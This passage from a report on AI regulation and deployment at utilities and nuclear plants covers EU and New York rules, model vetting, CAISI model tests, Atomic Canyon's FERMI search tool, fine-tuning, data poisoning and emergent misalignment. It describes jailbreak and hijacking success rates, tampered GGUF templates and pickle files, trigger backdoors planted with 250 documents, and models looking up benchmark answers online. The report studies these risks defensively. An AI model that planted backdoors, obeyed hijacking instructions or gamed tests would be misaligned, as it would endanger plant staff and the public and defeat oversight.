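Lawmakers delayed the duties partly because the technical standards were late. Words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently representative" need more detail before an engineer can apply them, and the EU leaves much of that detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 for delivery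 by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025. The standards bodies missed both dates.

EN 18286, on quality management, took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It covers how a provider should organise its work. CEN-CENELEC, which wrote the standard, describes it in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) as not specific to any sector. A grid company can use it to decide who signs off a test, but not to set a limit on dangerous recommendations. The remaining standards were still in development in October.

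### New York's inventory of AI in utilities

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. Companies that run the high-voltage grid must meet federal reliability standards, and nuclear plants need a federal licence, but these rules apply to AI only where it affects something they already regulate. Much of the rest is voluntary, like the NIST framework, or left to the states.

New York has gone further than most. Its audit of gas, water and electric utilities began on 17 September, according to Walton's *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (2026). Besides the inventory of AI uses, the state's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to disclose their AI policies and procedures. Utility Dive reported that the commission will judge these against "commonly accepted AI Governance frameworks" rather than a threshold of its own. Utilities must report twice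 a year and state whether each use involves generative AI or older machine learning, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The first reports were due in mid-November.

The New York order covers more systems than the European rules but requires much less for each. A utility has to list its tool for searching manuals and its outage warnings, both of which the European Commission would exclude, but it does not have to test either to any legal standard. In Europe, a company that concludes its system is not a safety component may never have to tell a regulator that the system exists, so a mistaken conclusion could stay hidden until an accident. A European regulator would benefit from copying the inventory, which costs little and would show which companies had classified the same kind of tool differently.

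### Whether the law should name a number

Neither the AI Act nor the New York order sets a maximum error rate. Besides the differences between sectors noted earlier, one reason not to set one is that amending a law takes years, whereas models change every few months. An error rate also means little without details of the test, since almost any model can get below 1% if the questions are easy enough. Article 9 still requires the provider to commit to a number, and an authority can later ask why the provider chose it.

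The same company chooses the limit, writes the test and marks it, so two grid companies could approve the same model under limits that differ a hundredfold, and both could call their limit appropriate. Their engineers would not learn which limit was right until an authority or a court examined the file, probably after something had gone wrong. Standards may narrow the range, but the public can see little of how they are developed. In November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had asked the Commission to make that process more open.

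The case against a universal error rate is convincing, but it does not justify letting providers also decide how good the test is. Suppose a company allows one dangerous recommendation in 100, and its model actually makes two. In 50 independent tests, the model would have about a 36% chance of making no dangerous recommendations (0.98^50), and the company could honestly report a perfect score. With 300 tests, the chance falls to about 0.2%. Regulators could let each company set its own limit, but require enough tests to support it and have someone else write them.

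## Checking a downloaded or purchased model

An operator who can't see a model's training data can still check where the model came from, what its files contain and how it performed in outside tests. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), a US government laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, has a short guide for staff who want to download a language model and run it themselves, and a water company could follow most of it.

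### Livermore's steps, from request to shared use

LLNL first has staff write down what the model will do, where it will run, who will use it, what data they will give it and what other systems it will connect to. A model that summarises public reports on one workstation is a much smaller risk than the same model with access to a database. Anyone who is unsure at any step must stop and ask their security officer.

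Staff then record the exact version, the download source, and the names, formats and checksums of the files. This prevents them from getting approval for one model and running another with a similar name.

The next check is the model's country of origin, because sanctions or data laws may restrict its use. LLNL gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models are rejected regardless of quality. The US Department of Energy does not allow DeepSeek's products, including its open weights, on its equipment or on any device that can reach its network.

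After checking the file format, staff look at where the training data came from. LLNL worries that a developer may have trained a permitted model on the output of a banned one. If the data's origin is unclear, staff must stop and ask. Read strictly, this rule would halt most requests, because developers disclose so little about their data.

The licence has to allow the intended use, including any fine-tuning. LLNL tells staff to keep a copy of the licence and pin the model version, which is sensible because terms can change between versions. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that new licences for Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

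Anyone who wants to share the running model with colleagues needs a review first, even if everything else is in order. A shared service needs logins, permissions, logs and rules for how long to keep data. Without the review, one engineer's experiment could become a tool that the night shift relies on but nobody maintains.

LLNL wants a model's tools to be read-only by default, with short-lived credentials and a person involved in any destructive action. Retrieved documents may contain false material or hidden instructions, so they should come from approved sources.

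The LLNL guide mostly explains when staff should consult a security officer, and leaves the answers to that officer. A rural water district may not have a security officer, so an industry body would have to fill that role. The guide also includes no test of whether the model can do its job, so a model could pass every step and still recommend the wrong chlorine dose.

### Files that can run code

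Many older models come as PyTorch files, which use Python's pickle format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding saved objects, which can call almost any function on the computer. An attacker could therefore write a file that copies passwords as soon as an engineer loads it. LLNL treats such files as high-risk. Recent versions of PyTorch block most of these calls by default, but an engineer struggling to load an old file may turn this protection off.

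A safetensors file is safer because loading it only copies numbers into memory. The file has a header listing the name, shape and position of each block of weights, followed by the weights. LLNL considers this format low-risk as long as nobody sets the software to load extra code as well. Some models require extra code, and enabling it through a setting such as "trust-remote-code" removes most of the benefit.

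GGUF is a popular format for running models on ordinary computers. Besides the weights, a GGUF file can contain a template, a small program that arranges the conversation before the model reads it. Someone who tampered with the template could add a hidden instruction to every question. LLNL advises staff to examine this extra content with suitable tools.

The University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely* recommends scanning all model files before loading them, with an additional scanner for pickle files. Because scanners can miss new attacks, LLNL also wants staff to run the model in a container or sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, with access only to the data it needs and no outbound internet connection. I would rank the sandbox above scanning because it limits the damage from code that a scanner misses.

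### What a hash or signature proves

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and changing a single weight gives a completely different number. The University of Oxford tells users to compare the hash of their download with the value in the developer's own repository and to discard the file if they differ. This check detects damaged downloads and altered copies. It fails if an attacker takes over the developer's account, because they can then replace both the file and the published hash.

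A digital signature helps with that problem. The developer computes the file's hash, *H*(file), and uses a secret private key to produce a signature:

*s* = Sign(private key, *H*(file))

The operator recomputes the hash and runs a check with the developer's public key:

Verify(public key, *H*(file), *s*)

The signature check succeeds only if someone with the private key signed that exact file. An attacker who controls the download page but lacks the private key cannot produce a valid signature, but the operator needs to get the public key from somewhere the attacker cannot change it.

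A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since it was signed, but the model may still behave badly. If a developer signs a model that gives wrong doses or contains a backdoor, the signature check will still pass. Similarly, an intact seal on a chlorine drum shows that nobody has opened it since it left the factory, but the factory may have filled it with the wrong chemical.

Signatures also cover only the original file. Operators often quantise a model, which means rounding its weights so that it needs less memory. This creates a new file with a new hash. A water company that downloads a stranger's quantised copy cannot check it against the developer's signature, so it should quantise the original itself and test the result.

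### Bills of materials

A bill of materials for AI extends the software list that the joint guidance recommends. It can record the base model, any fine-tuning, the datasets, the licences and each file's hash. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software lists, have fields for models and datasets.

Such a list is most useful when someone finds a fault in a model. A utility with 30 AI products could search its lists for the faulty model instead of calling 30 vendors. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from.

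An operator can check some entries, for example by recomputing a file's hash, but has to trust the vendor on others, such as the list of training data, which it cannot confirm by looking at the weights. Vendors also have reasons to leave things out. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese developers of training on the output of American models in breach of the owners' terms. A developer that had done this would be unlikely to list that output among its training data.

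### The US government's tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has tested several Chinese open-weight models, including some of the most capable models an operator can download.

CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, it compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber-security tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

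In CAISI's security tests, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions designed to divert them from their task. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The first result matters more to a utility, because outsiders may have written the e-mails or work orders that its agents read.

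CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, using nine benchmarks and comparing it with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6. To combine the scores, CAISI gave each model *i* an ability *θ_i* and each task *j* a difficulty *δ_j*, and assumed that the chance of success was

*p_ij* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ_i* − *δ_j*)))

CAISI then expressed ability on a scale where every 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance. CAISI put DeepSeek about eight months behind the leading American models.

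CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) covers what was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The scores below, in per cent, show how much the choice of test matters.

| Model | GPQA Diamond (public science questions) | SWE-Bench Verified (public software repairs) | PortBench (private test of rewriting programs in another language) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 91.4 | 75.3 | 41.7 |
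| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.4 | 73.6 | 43.8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 90.9 | 87.1 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| Mythos Preview | 92.9 | 89.6 | 80.1 |

The five models differ far more in their private test scores than in their science scores, perhaps because developers could not train on the private test's questions, or perhaps because that test is harder. An operator who saw only the science scores might think the models were interchangeable.

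Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the most capable American models reached step 28.5.

CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, on 17 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. In their own simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic, which sells competing models, published their work.

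### How far to trust the evaluator

CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, and a presidential plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said of the first DeepSeek evaluation that "American AI dominates". A reader could reasonably suspect that the evaluators knew which result their employer wanted.

CAISI has nevertheless published results that favour Chinese models. In 2025 it found that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. It also reported that none of the public hijacking attacks it tried had worked on GLM-5.2. An operator still relying on the 2025 findings would be wrong about price and might wrongly assume that every Chinese model is easy to hijack.

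Other testers have also found that open models lag behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber-security tasks. Barry, of the research group Epoch AI, reached a similar estimate for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

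The choice of tests is open to dispute. DeepSeek's own selection of benchmarks put V4 Pro level with American models released two months earlier, rather than eight. CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, which guards well against cherry-picking, but outsiders cannot inspect the private benchmarks in it. Models can sometimes solve public tests by finding the answers online. CAISI found that GPT-5 did this three times and OpenAI's o3 once on Cybench, a public cyber-security test. It found no DeepSeek model doing so.

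The choice of comparison models matters too. A utility that needs a downloadable model gains little from learning that a closed one is better. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the main reported finding was that it lagged behind leading American models. But in CAISI's scores it also beat gpt-oss, the American open-weight model in the comparison, on seven of eight benchmarks.

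An article in Just Security proposes a single standard for American and foreign models, whether open or closed. This would address much of the complaint about national bias, though the article predicts that no Chinese model would currently come close to passing. Even with a neutral standard, a water company would need to run its own tests, because none of CAISI's benchmarks tests whether a model can choose a safe chlorine dose.

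### Renting a changing model or maintaining a frozen one

CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers and warned that the developers' hosted versions might give different results, especially on security. A hosted service can include filters and hidden instructions that are not part of the downloaded weights. The developer can also change the filters, instructions or weights without changing the product's name.

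A water company that rents a model should ask for a fixed, dated version and advance notice of changes. It can also ask the model the same 200 questions every night, investigate any change in the answers, and retest the model fully after any update.

Access is another concern. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot planned to release the weights within days, which would let other companies host the model.

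An operator that downloads the weights can keep them unchanged for years, but it needs computing infrastructure to run them. For this reason, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish between releasing a model and making it accessible. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Holding it in memory would take at least eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes each, and processing questions would require additional memory.

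The operator also takes over maintenance. The software that runs the model needs security patches, and a patch can slightly change the model's answers even though the weights stay the same. If someone discovers a new way to hijack the model, the developer may fix it only in the next version. The operator must then either keep a model with a known weakness or test a replacement.

LLNL treats running one's own model as a fallback for technical needs that its preferred options cannot meet. One of those options is a central service that offers open-weight models and has staff who track which models meet the laboratory's policy. Small utilities could share a similar service, as long as it kept old versions available and did not move everyone to a new version on the same day.

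A rented model is probably good enough for searching manuals if the vendor gives notice of changes, since technicians can check the page. A model that suggests chlorine doses should stay unchanged between approved updates, so that control-room staff use the version the engineers tested.

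## A model trained for a nuclear power plant

Diablo Canyon, California's only working nuclear power plant, has a document-search tool called Neutron Enterprise. A start-up called Atomic Canyon developed the tool and trained its search models, named FERMI, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The case helps to show when an operator should pay for a model trained for its own industry and when a general one would do.

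### Fifty-three million pages and a supercomputer

Staff at Diablo Canyon spend about 15,000 hours a year looking for documents, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI*. That is full-time work for seven or eight people. A general search engine would not recognize the plant's part numbers and abbreviations.

In early 2024 Atomic Canyon began downloading the public records of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The records run to about 53 million pages and cover every American reactor since 1980. Oak Ridge National Laboratory says that the commercial models the team tried all struggled with nuclear jargon. Atomic Canyon's founder, Trey Lauderdale, told Utility Dive that the company also failed when it tried to train more general language models on the records. Neither account names the models or gives an error rate. The attempts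 date from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the models an operator could buy today.

Power Magazine reports that Lauderdale's team then realised it needed a search model that could handle nuclear terms, rather than a new large language model. Oak Ridge awarded the company 20,000 hours of processor time on Frontier, one of the world's fastest supercomputers.

FERMI's base model used only a small part of that. Atomic Canyon's *fermi-bert-1024*, the base model's documentation, describes a 10-hour run on 128 processors, or 1,280 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour, the run would cost less than $4,000. Experiments and failed runs would add to the cost, but an industry body could afford the work and would not need a supercomputer.

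During training, software hid some of the words in each text, and the model learned to guess them from the surrounding words. The training text was 40% Wikipedia, 30% Books3 and 30% NRC records, so Nuclear Engineering International is wrong to say that Atomic Canyon trained FERMI "exclusively" on nuclear pages. Books3 is a collection of pirated books that has featured in copyright suits against AI developers. A plant that followed Livermore's checks on training data would want a lawyer's opinion before using the model.

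FERMI learned nuclear language from nuclear documents. Atomic Canyon also gave the model its own vocabulary, in which "NRC" is a single piece of text instead of several fragments. It then used MS MARCO, a public collection of ordinary web questions and matching passages, to teach the model to search. Most of those questions had nothing to do with reactors.

The plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), installed eight Nvidia H100 processors on site and runs the tool without cloud access to keep sensitive documents there. FERMI itself needs much less hardware than this. Atomic Canyon's *fermi-512* lists 110 million weights for the smaller version, which would take up 0.44 gigabytes at four bytes each and fit on a laptop. The processors are presumably for heavier work, such as reading scanned pages, indexing them and generating text.

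### How FERMI ranks documents

FERMI finds text but does not write it. Neutron Enterprise also produces short summaries, which require a separate language model. The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* reported these summaries in April 2025, and Nuclear News' *PG&E launches AI solution at Diablo Canyon* (2024) lists generative functions alongside the search functions.

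Atomic Canyon's *fermi-1024* includes a sample question about the maximum heat load per spent fuel assembly in the EOS-37PTH, a canister for storing used reactor fuel. FERMI reads the question and gives every word *j* in its vocabulary a weight:

*w_j* = log(1 + max(0, max_i *z_ij*))

Here *z_ij* measures how strongly the word at position *i* in the text suggests word *j*. Most weights are zero, so the result is a sparse vector. A word can get a nonzero weight without appearing in the text. For example, a passage containing "up to 3.5 kW" might give "maximum" some weight.

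FERMI weighs every passage in the archive in the same way, in advance. When a question arrives, the software multiplies the question's weight for each word, *q_j*, by the passage's weight for it, *d_j*, and adds up the results:

score = Σ_j *q_j* *d_j*

The passages with the highest scores go to the top of the list. The sample passage proposes two new arrangements for loading the canister, with up to 3.5 kilowatts per assembly. Suppose the archive also holds an older record with a lower limit. With invented weights for three terms, the scores might be:

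| Term | Question | Newer passage | Older passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EOS-37PTH | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| heat | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| maximum | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| **Score** | | **5.8** | **6.3** |

The older record ranks first because its wording is closer to the question. The formula does not account for dates or whether the regulator approved a change. Sorting by date would not solve the problem, since a canister certified under the earlier terms may still have to meet the earlier limit.

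### Errors that a good search does not remove

Retrieval makes a language model less likely to invent a heat limit and gives the engineer a source to check. Richard Klafter, Atomic Canyon's head of engineering, told Oak Ridge National Laboratory that the wrong content makes language models hallucinate, which is why the company built the search model first.

The search does not always find the right passage. Atomic Canyon (2024) reported that an early version put the correct result in the top ten about 98% of the time and in the top five about 93%. If the software passed only the top five results to a language model, the model would answer about seven questions in 100 without the correct source.

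Lauderdale told The Markup that staff can return to their old search methods if the AI finds nothing. But they will do that only if they realize the AI has missed something. An engineer who asks whether a type of valve has failed before, and sees no failures listed, may conclude that there were none.

An answer based on a superseded procedure is harder to notice, because the page reference will match when an engineer checks it. Plants already keep registers of current procedures, and the software should use them to exclude withdrawn versions before it ranks documents. Old scans, such as the many records Diablo Canyon converted from microfiche, also need checking because a misread decimal point could change a limit tenfold.

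The language model can also summarise the right page inaccurately. The Markup points out that such an error would not change the document itself. But that protects only the staff who then read the document.

### The claim of 40% better accuracy

Utility Dive reported in 2024 that Atomic Canyon says FERMI's results are "40% more accurate and twice as efficient as existing solutions". Atomic Canyon's listing on Microsoft's online marketplace makes the comparison with "general-purpose alternatives" instead, and names neither the alternatives nor the test.

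Atomic Canyon has published a more precise comparison using FermiBench, its own set of nuclear search questions. The two FERMI models score 0.74 and 0.72, about 16% and 13% higher than the 0.64 scored by a general search model of the same kind. Even the shortfall from a perfect score drops by at most 28%, from 0.36 to 0.26. The 40% figure may come from a different test or a comparison with a weaker model, but until the company says which, a buyer should use the lower figures.

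The scoring rule, NDCG@10, rewards a search tool for placing relevant documents near the top of its first ten results. If a question has one correct document, at rank *r*, the score is

1 / log₂(*r* + 1)

The score is 1 when the correct document is ranked first, 0.63 when it is second and 0.29 when it is tenth. An average of 0.74 is only somewhat better than always ranking the correct document second. On two tests of general search, FERMI and its competitor score almost the same, so the gain seems to be specific to nuclear text.

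Atomic Canyon wrote the benchmark, ran the comparison and sells the product. It released its testing software so that others could reproduce the scores, but those scores are weak evidence of how well FERMI would search one plant's private records. Before relying on FERMI, a plant should collect perhaps 300 questions from its own technicians and have experienced staff identify the current document for each. It should then run FERMI, a recent general search model and its existing keyword search on the same questions. It should count withdrawn documents in the results separately from wrong summaries, because FermiBench's search scores do not cover summaries.

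A shared test would save each plant some of this work. In September 2025 the industry had no standard benchmark, according to Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks* (2025). Atomic Canyon and Idaho National Laboratory planned to create an open one within six months. The laboratory's involvement is welcome, but helping to write the benchmark gives Atomic Canyon, a vendor, an advantage on it.

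### From one plant to the whole industry

PG&E started with public regulatory records and planned to add the plant's own documents later in 2025. Maureen Zawalick, a vice president at the plant, has since reported higher productivity "in certain areas" but has not said how many hours were saved.

On 18 August 2026, Atomic Canyon launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) for American plants. The company developed NIVA with EPRI and two other industry groups, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and the Nuclear Energy Institute. Lauderdale told Axios that the groups chose Atomic Canyon through a competition (*The nuclear industry has a new AI tool*, 2026). Nvidia, whose chips run the Diablo Canyon system, has invested in Atomic Canyon.

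NIVA has one assistant for technical and regulatory guidance and another for reports of past events at plants. FERMI does the searching, and the answers include citations, according to *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (World Nuclear News). Early users in the six-month pilot included Constellation, which operates 21 reactors. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, March 2026) labels every screenshot "UNVERIFIED OUTPUT", and the finished product should show the same warning on its screens.

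The launch coverage in Axios, World Nuclear News and Nuclear Engineering International gives no error rate from the pilot. Nuclear Engineering International nevertheless writes that testing at Diablo Canyon proved the AI could handle nuclear jargon without dangerous errors.

Atomic Canyon's next assistant will suggest which component may have failed and guide staff through the troubleshooting. It will also cite its sources, but a citation only lets staff check what a manual says about a pump, not whether the pump caused the problem. The assistant is closer to the water plant's model for suggesting chlorine doses than to that plant's tool for searching manuals, and it needs to be tested on real past faults whose causes engineers know.

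The operators of most American reactors have accepted an offer of AI tools, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). The article adds that NIVA and products from a rival, Nuclearn, report to people and are not used in plant operations.

### What the nuclear regulator has said

The NRC has been fairly relaxed about such uses. In Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), an NRC official says existing rules are flexible enough for AI, but that it is harder to verify that a system's answers are explainable. The agency was considering whether to write a single guide.

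A report that the NRC sponsored in 2024 found fewer than 100 gaps in its rules and no practical outside standards to fill them, The Markup reported. An NRC working group later discussed nine options for guidance, including an informal desk guide and a full regulatory guide. On a page updated in November 2026, the NRC still calls its approach "evolving". (The page says "super intelligence" where it used to say AI, because a September executive order told agencies to change the term.)

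Plants can probably use a language model to search documents without special AI rules, because federal quality rules already require them to control which version of a procedure staff use, however staff find it. Using a model for advice is more difficult. A Nuclear Engineering International review of the NRC's guides notes that only certified professionals may carry out some radiation safety tasks, which limits what a model could take over.

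Oversight of Diablo Canyon's tool has been largely informal. Atomic Canyon briefed the NRC voluntarily, and the state's independent safety committee for the plant learned of the project from the news. After two visits, the committee had no safety concerns. That seems reasonable for a search tool, but a regulator should not have to depend on voluntary briefings to learn about a tool that diagnoses faults.

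The NRC also uses AI, and its chief data officer says the technology is shortening licensing reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). If applicants and the regulator relied on the same search model, both could miss the same document, so the NRC should keep a different way of searching its records.

### Fine-tuning a small model on site

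An operator could instead adapt a language model that writes answers. In *Testing Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Power System Analysis*, Slavchev, Keller and colleagues (2026) did this at Texas A&M University with Llama 3.2, an open-weight model with about 3 billion weights. They photographed textbook pages, had OpenAI's GPT-4o turn them into questions and answers, and fine-tuned Llama on these examples using one workstation processor.

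They could use such modest hardware because of a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights *W* alone and trains a small correction:

*W′* = *W* + *BA*

*B* is a tall, narrow grid of numbers and *A* is a short, wide one. If *W* has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it contains 9 million weights. If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, the correction needs only 48,000.

The researchers held back 10% of the examples for testing. The tuned model scored 0.7735 on BERTScore, which measures how similar an answer's meaning is to a reference answer. Its perplexity was about 7.16, so it typically gave the actual next piece of text a probability of about 14% (1/7.16). The researchers did not report either score for the original model, so these results are not evidence that fine-tuning helped. The test examples also came from the same textbook pages as the training examples, and an answer could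 get a high BERTScore even if it gave the wrong voltage.

Slavchev and colleagues compared the original and tuned models on the output of a simulated Hawaiian grid. Both correctly reported 27.60 megawatts at one connection point and found no voltage violations. The original model listed the results mechanically, while the tuned one connected them and sounded more like an engineer. The tuned model's answers also tended to have similar lengths and structures, and some were too short. Its more professional tone could make staff less likely to question a mistake.

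Ordinary software performs every calculation in the system, and the language model only explains the results. This arrangement needs no fine-tuning and may be the most useful part of the system for accuracy. The prototype does not check retrieved passages for contradictions, so an old limit and a new one could both reach the model without a warning. Slavchev and colleagues plan to add such a check.

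The finished system runs offline, but creating its training examples required sending textbook pages to GPT-4o. Doing the same with a plant's confidential procedures would be unacceptable, so an operator would need a capable local model or its own engineers to write the examples. The operator would also have to repeat its safety tests, since fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards.

### When domain training is worth its cost

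An operator should first try a recent general model with good retrieval, a list of local abbreviations and a filter for withdrawn documents. Southern Nuclear, for example, has adopted Microsoft's Copilot agents, according to Nuclear News' *AI at work*. *Nuclearn Deploys Gamma2 AI to Revolutionize Nuclear Plant Operations* (Oxford, 2025) reports that Nuclearn has built a 32-billion-parameter language model specifically for the nuclear industry. A plant could compare the two by giving them the same 300 questions.

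Special training is worth only as much as it improves on the general model. Suppose an hour of staff time costs $100, so Diablo Canyon's searches cost $1.5 million a year. If a general tool saved 50% of that and a nuclear one saved 55%, the special training would be worth the difference of $75,000 a year to the plant, not the full $825,000. That might not pay for one plant's own model and the staff to maintain it, but it could easily justify a plant's share of a model that dozens of reactors use.

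Training a search model is easier to justify than fine-tuning a language model. A search model takes little computing power to run and cannot produce a made-up procedure, and engineers can measure how often it finds the right one. Fine-tuning makes sense when a general language model keeps failing at a stable task, such as writing reports in a fixed format. It works poorly for facts that change, because a model trained on an old procedure may keep repeating it.

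## Training data that makes a model unsafe, and training that protects it

A model fine-tuned on a utility's maintenance records may learn outdated procedures. A small number of bad examples can also change how the model behaves, sometimes on subjects unrelated to maintenance, and ordinary tests may miss the change.

Bad examples get into training data by accident or through data poisoning, when someone plants them on purpose. Poisoning can create a backdoor, which is unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. A model with a backdoor could suggest sensible chlorine doses in every test but a harmful one when a work order contained the trigger. Testers who don't know the trigger are unlikely to find the backdoor.

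### Why 250 documents can be enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model was normally trained on about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per weight, so the largest received over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and ran each combination of model size and number of poisoned documents three times. Including some extra runs on more or less text, they trained 72 models.

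They tried to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise, a behaviour that is harmless and easy to measure. They measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 or 500 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker might control 0.1%, or about 155,000 documents of the same length for this model. An attacker could get 250 documents onto the public web far more easily. Adding more clean text also gives a developer little protection.

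Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which a utility might do itself. Here the trigger made a backdoored model comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Without the trigger, the model still refused such requests and scored about the same as an unpoisoned model on standard tests.

A backdoor that made an agent take a specific wrong action might need more than 250 examples, because producing gibberish is a simpler behaviour. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive a developer's later safety training, though they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one. Even so, an operator should not assume that many thousands of good records will make a few hundred bad ones harmless.

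### Emergent misalignment

Bad training examples can make a model unsafe even without a trigger or an attacker. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means behaving in ways that conflict with what developers and users want. The model's accuracy also fell to 47.4% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

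When the requests were for insecure code to use in teaching, training on the same answers produced almost no broad misalignment, so the code alone did not explain the change.

A study from OpenAI is closer to a utility's situation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including car maintenance. When someone asked the model trained on bad car advice how to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and a reviewer is less likely to notice it. In mixed datasets, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

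The researchers then compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They found a component that responds strongly to the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. They explain this by proposing that a model learns many characters, or personas, during pretraining. A malicious persona makes bad advice more likely, so training on bad advice strengthens that persona and, with it, the persona's other behaviour.

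Later work supports this account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of internal directions that exist before fine-tuning, and blocking them throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar features to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers made from them did. A utility that turns its records into questions and answers, as the Texas A&M researchers did with textbook pages, should therefore check the converted examples as well as the originals.

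### Repairs that leave some of the problem behind

The damage looks easy to repair. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained a misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice lowered the score to 0.5%.

However, such a score depends on how the questions are asked. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard test questions were misaligned. When the researchers told it to answer the same questions in a code template, which resembled the insecure training data, the figure was 22.3%.

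Training on good data afterwards worked better than mixing it in. After training on 10,000 helpful examples, the model gave misaligned answers in 0.41% of cases with the code template and about 0.1% without it. That is a large improvement, but the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

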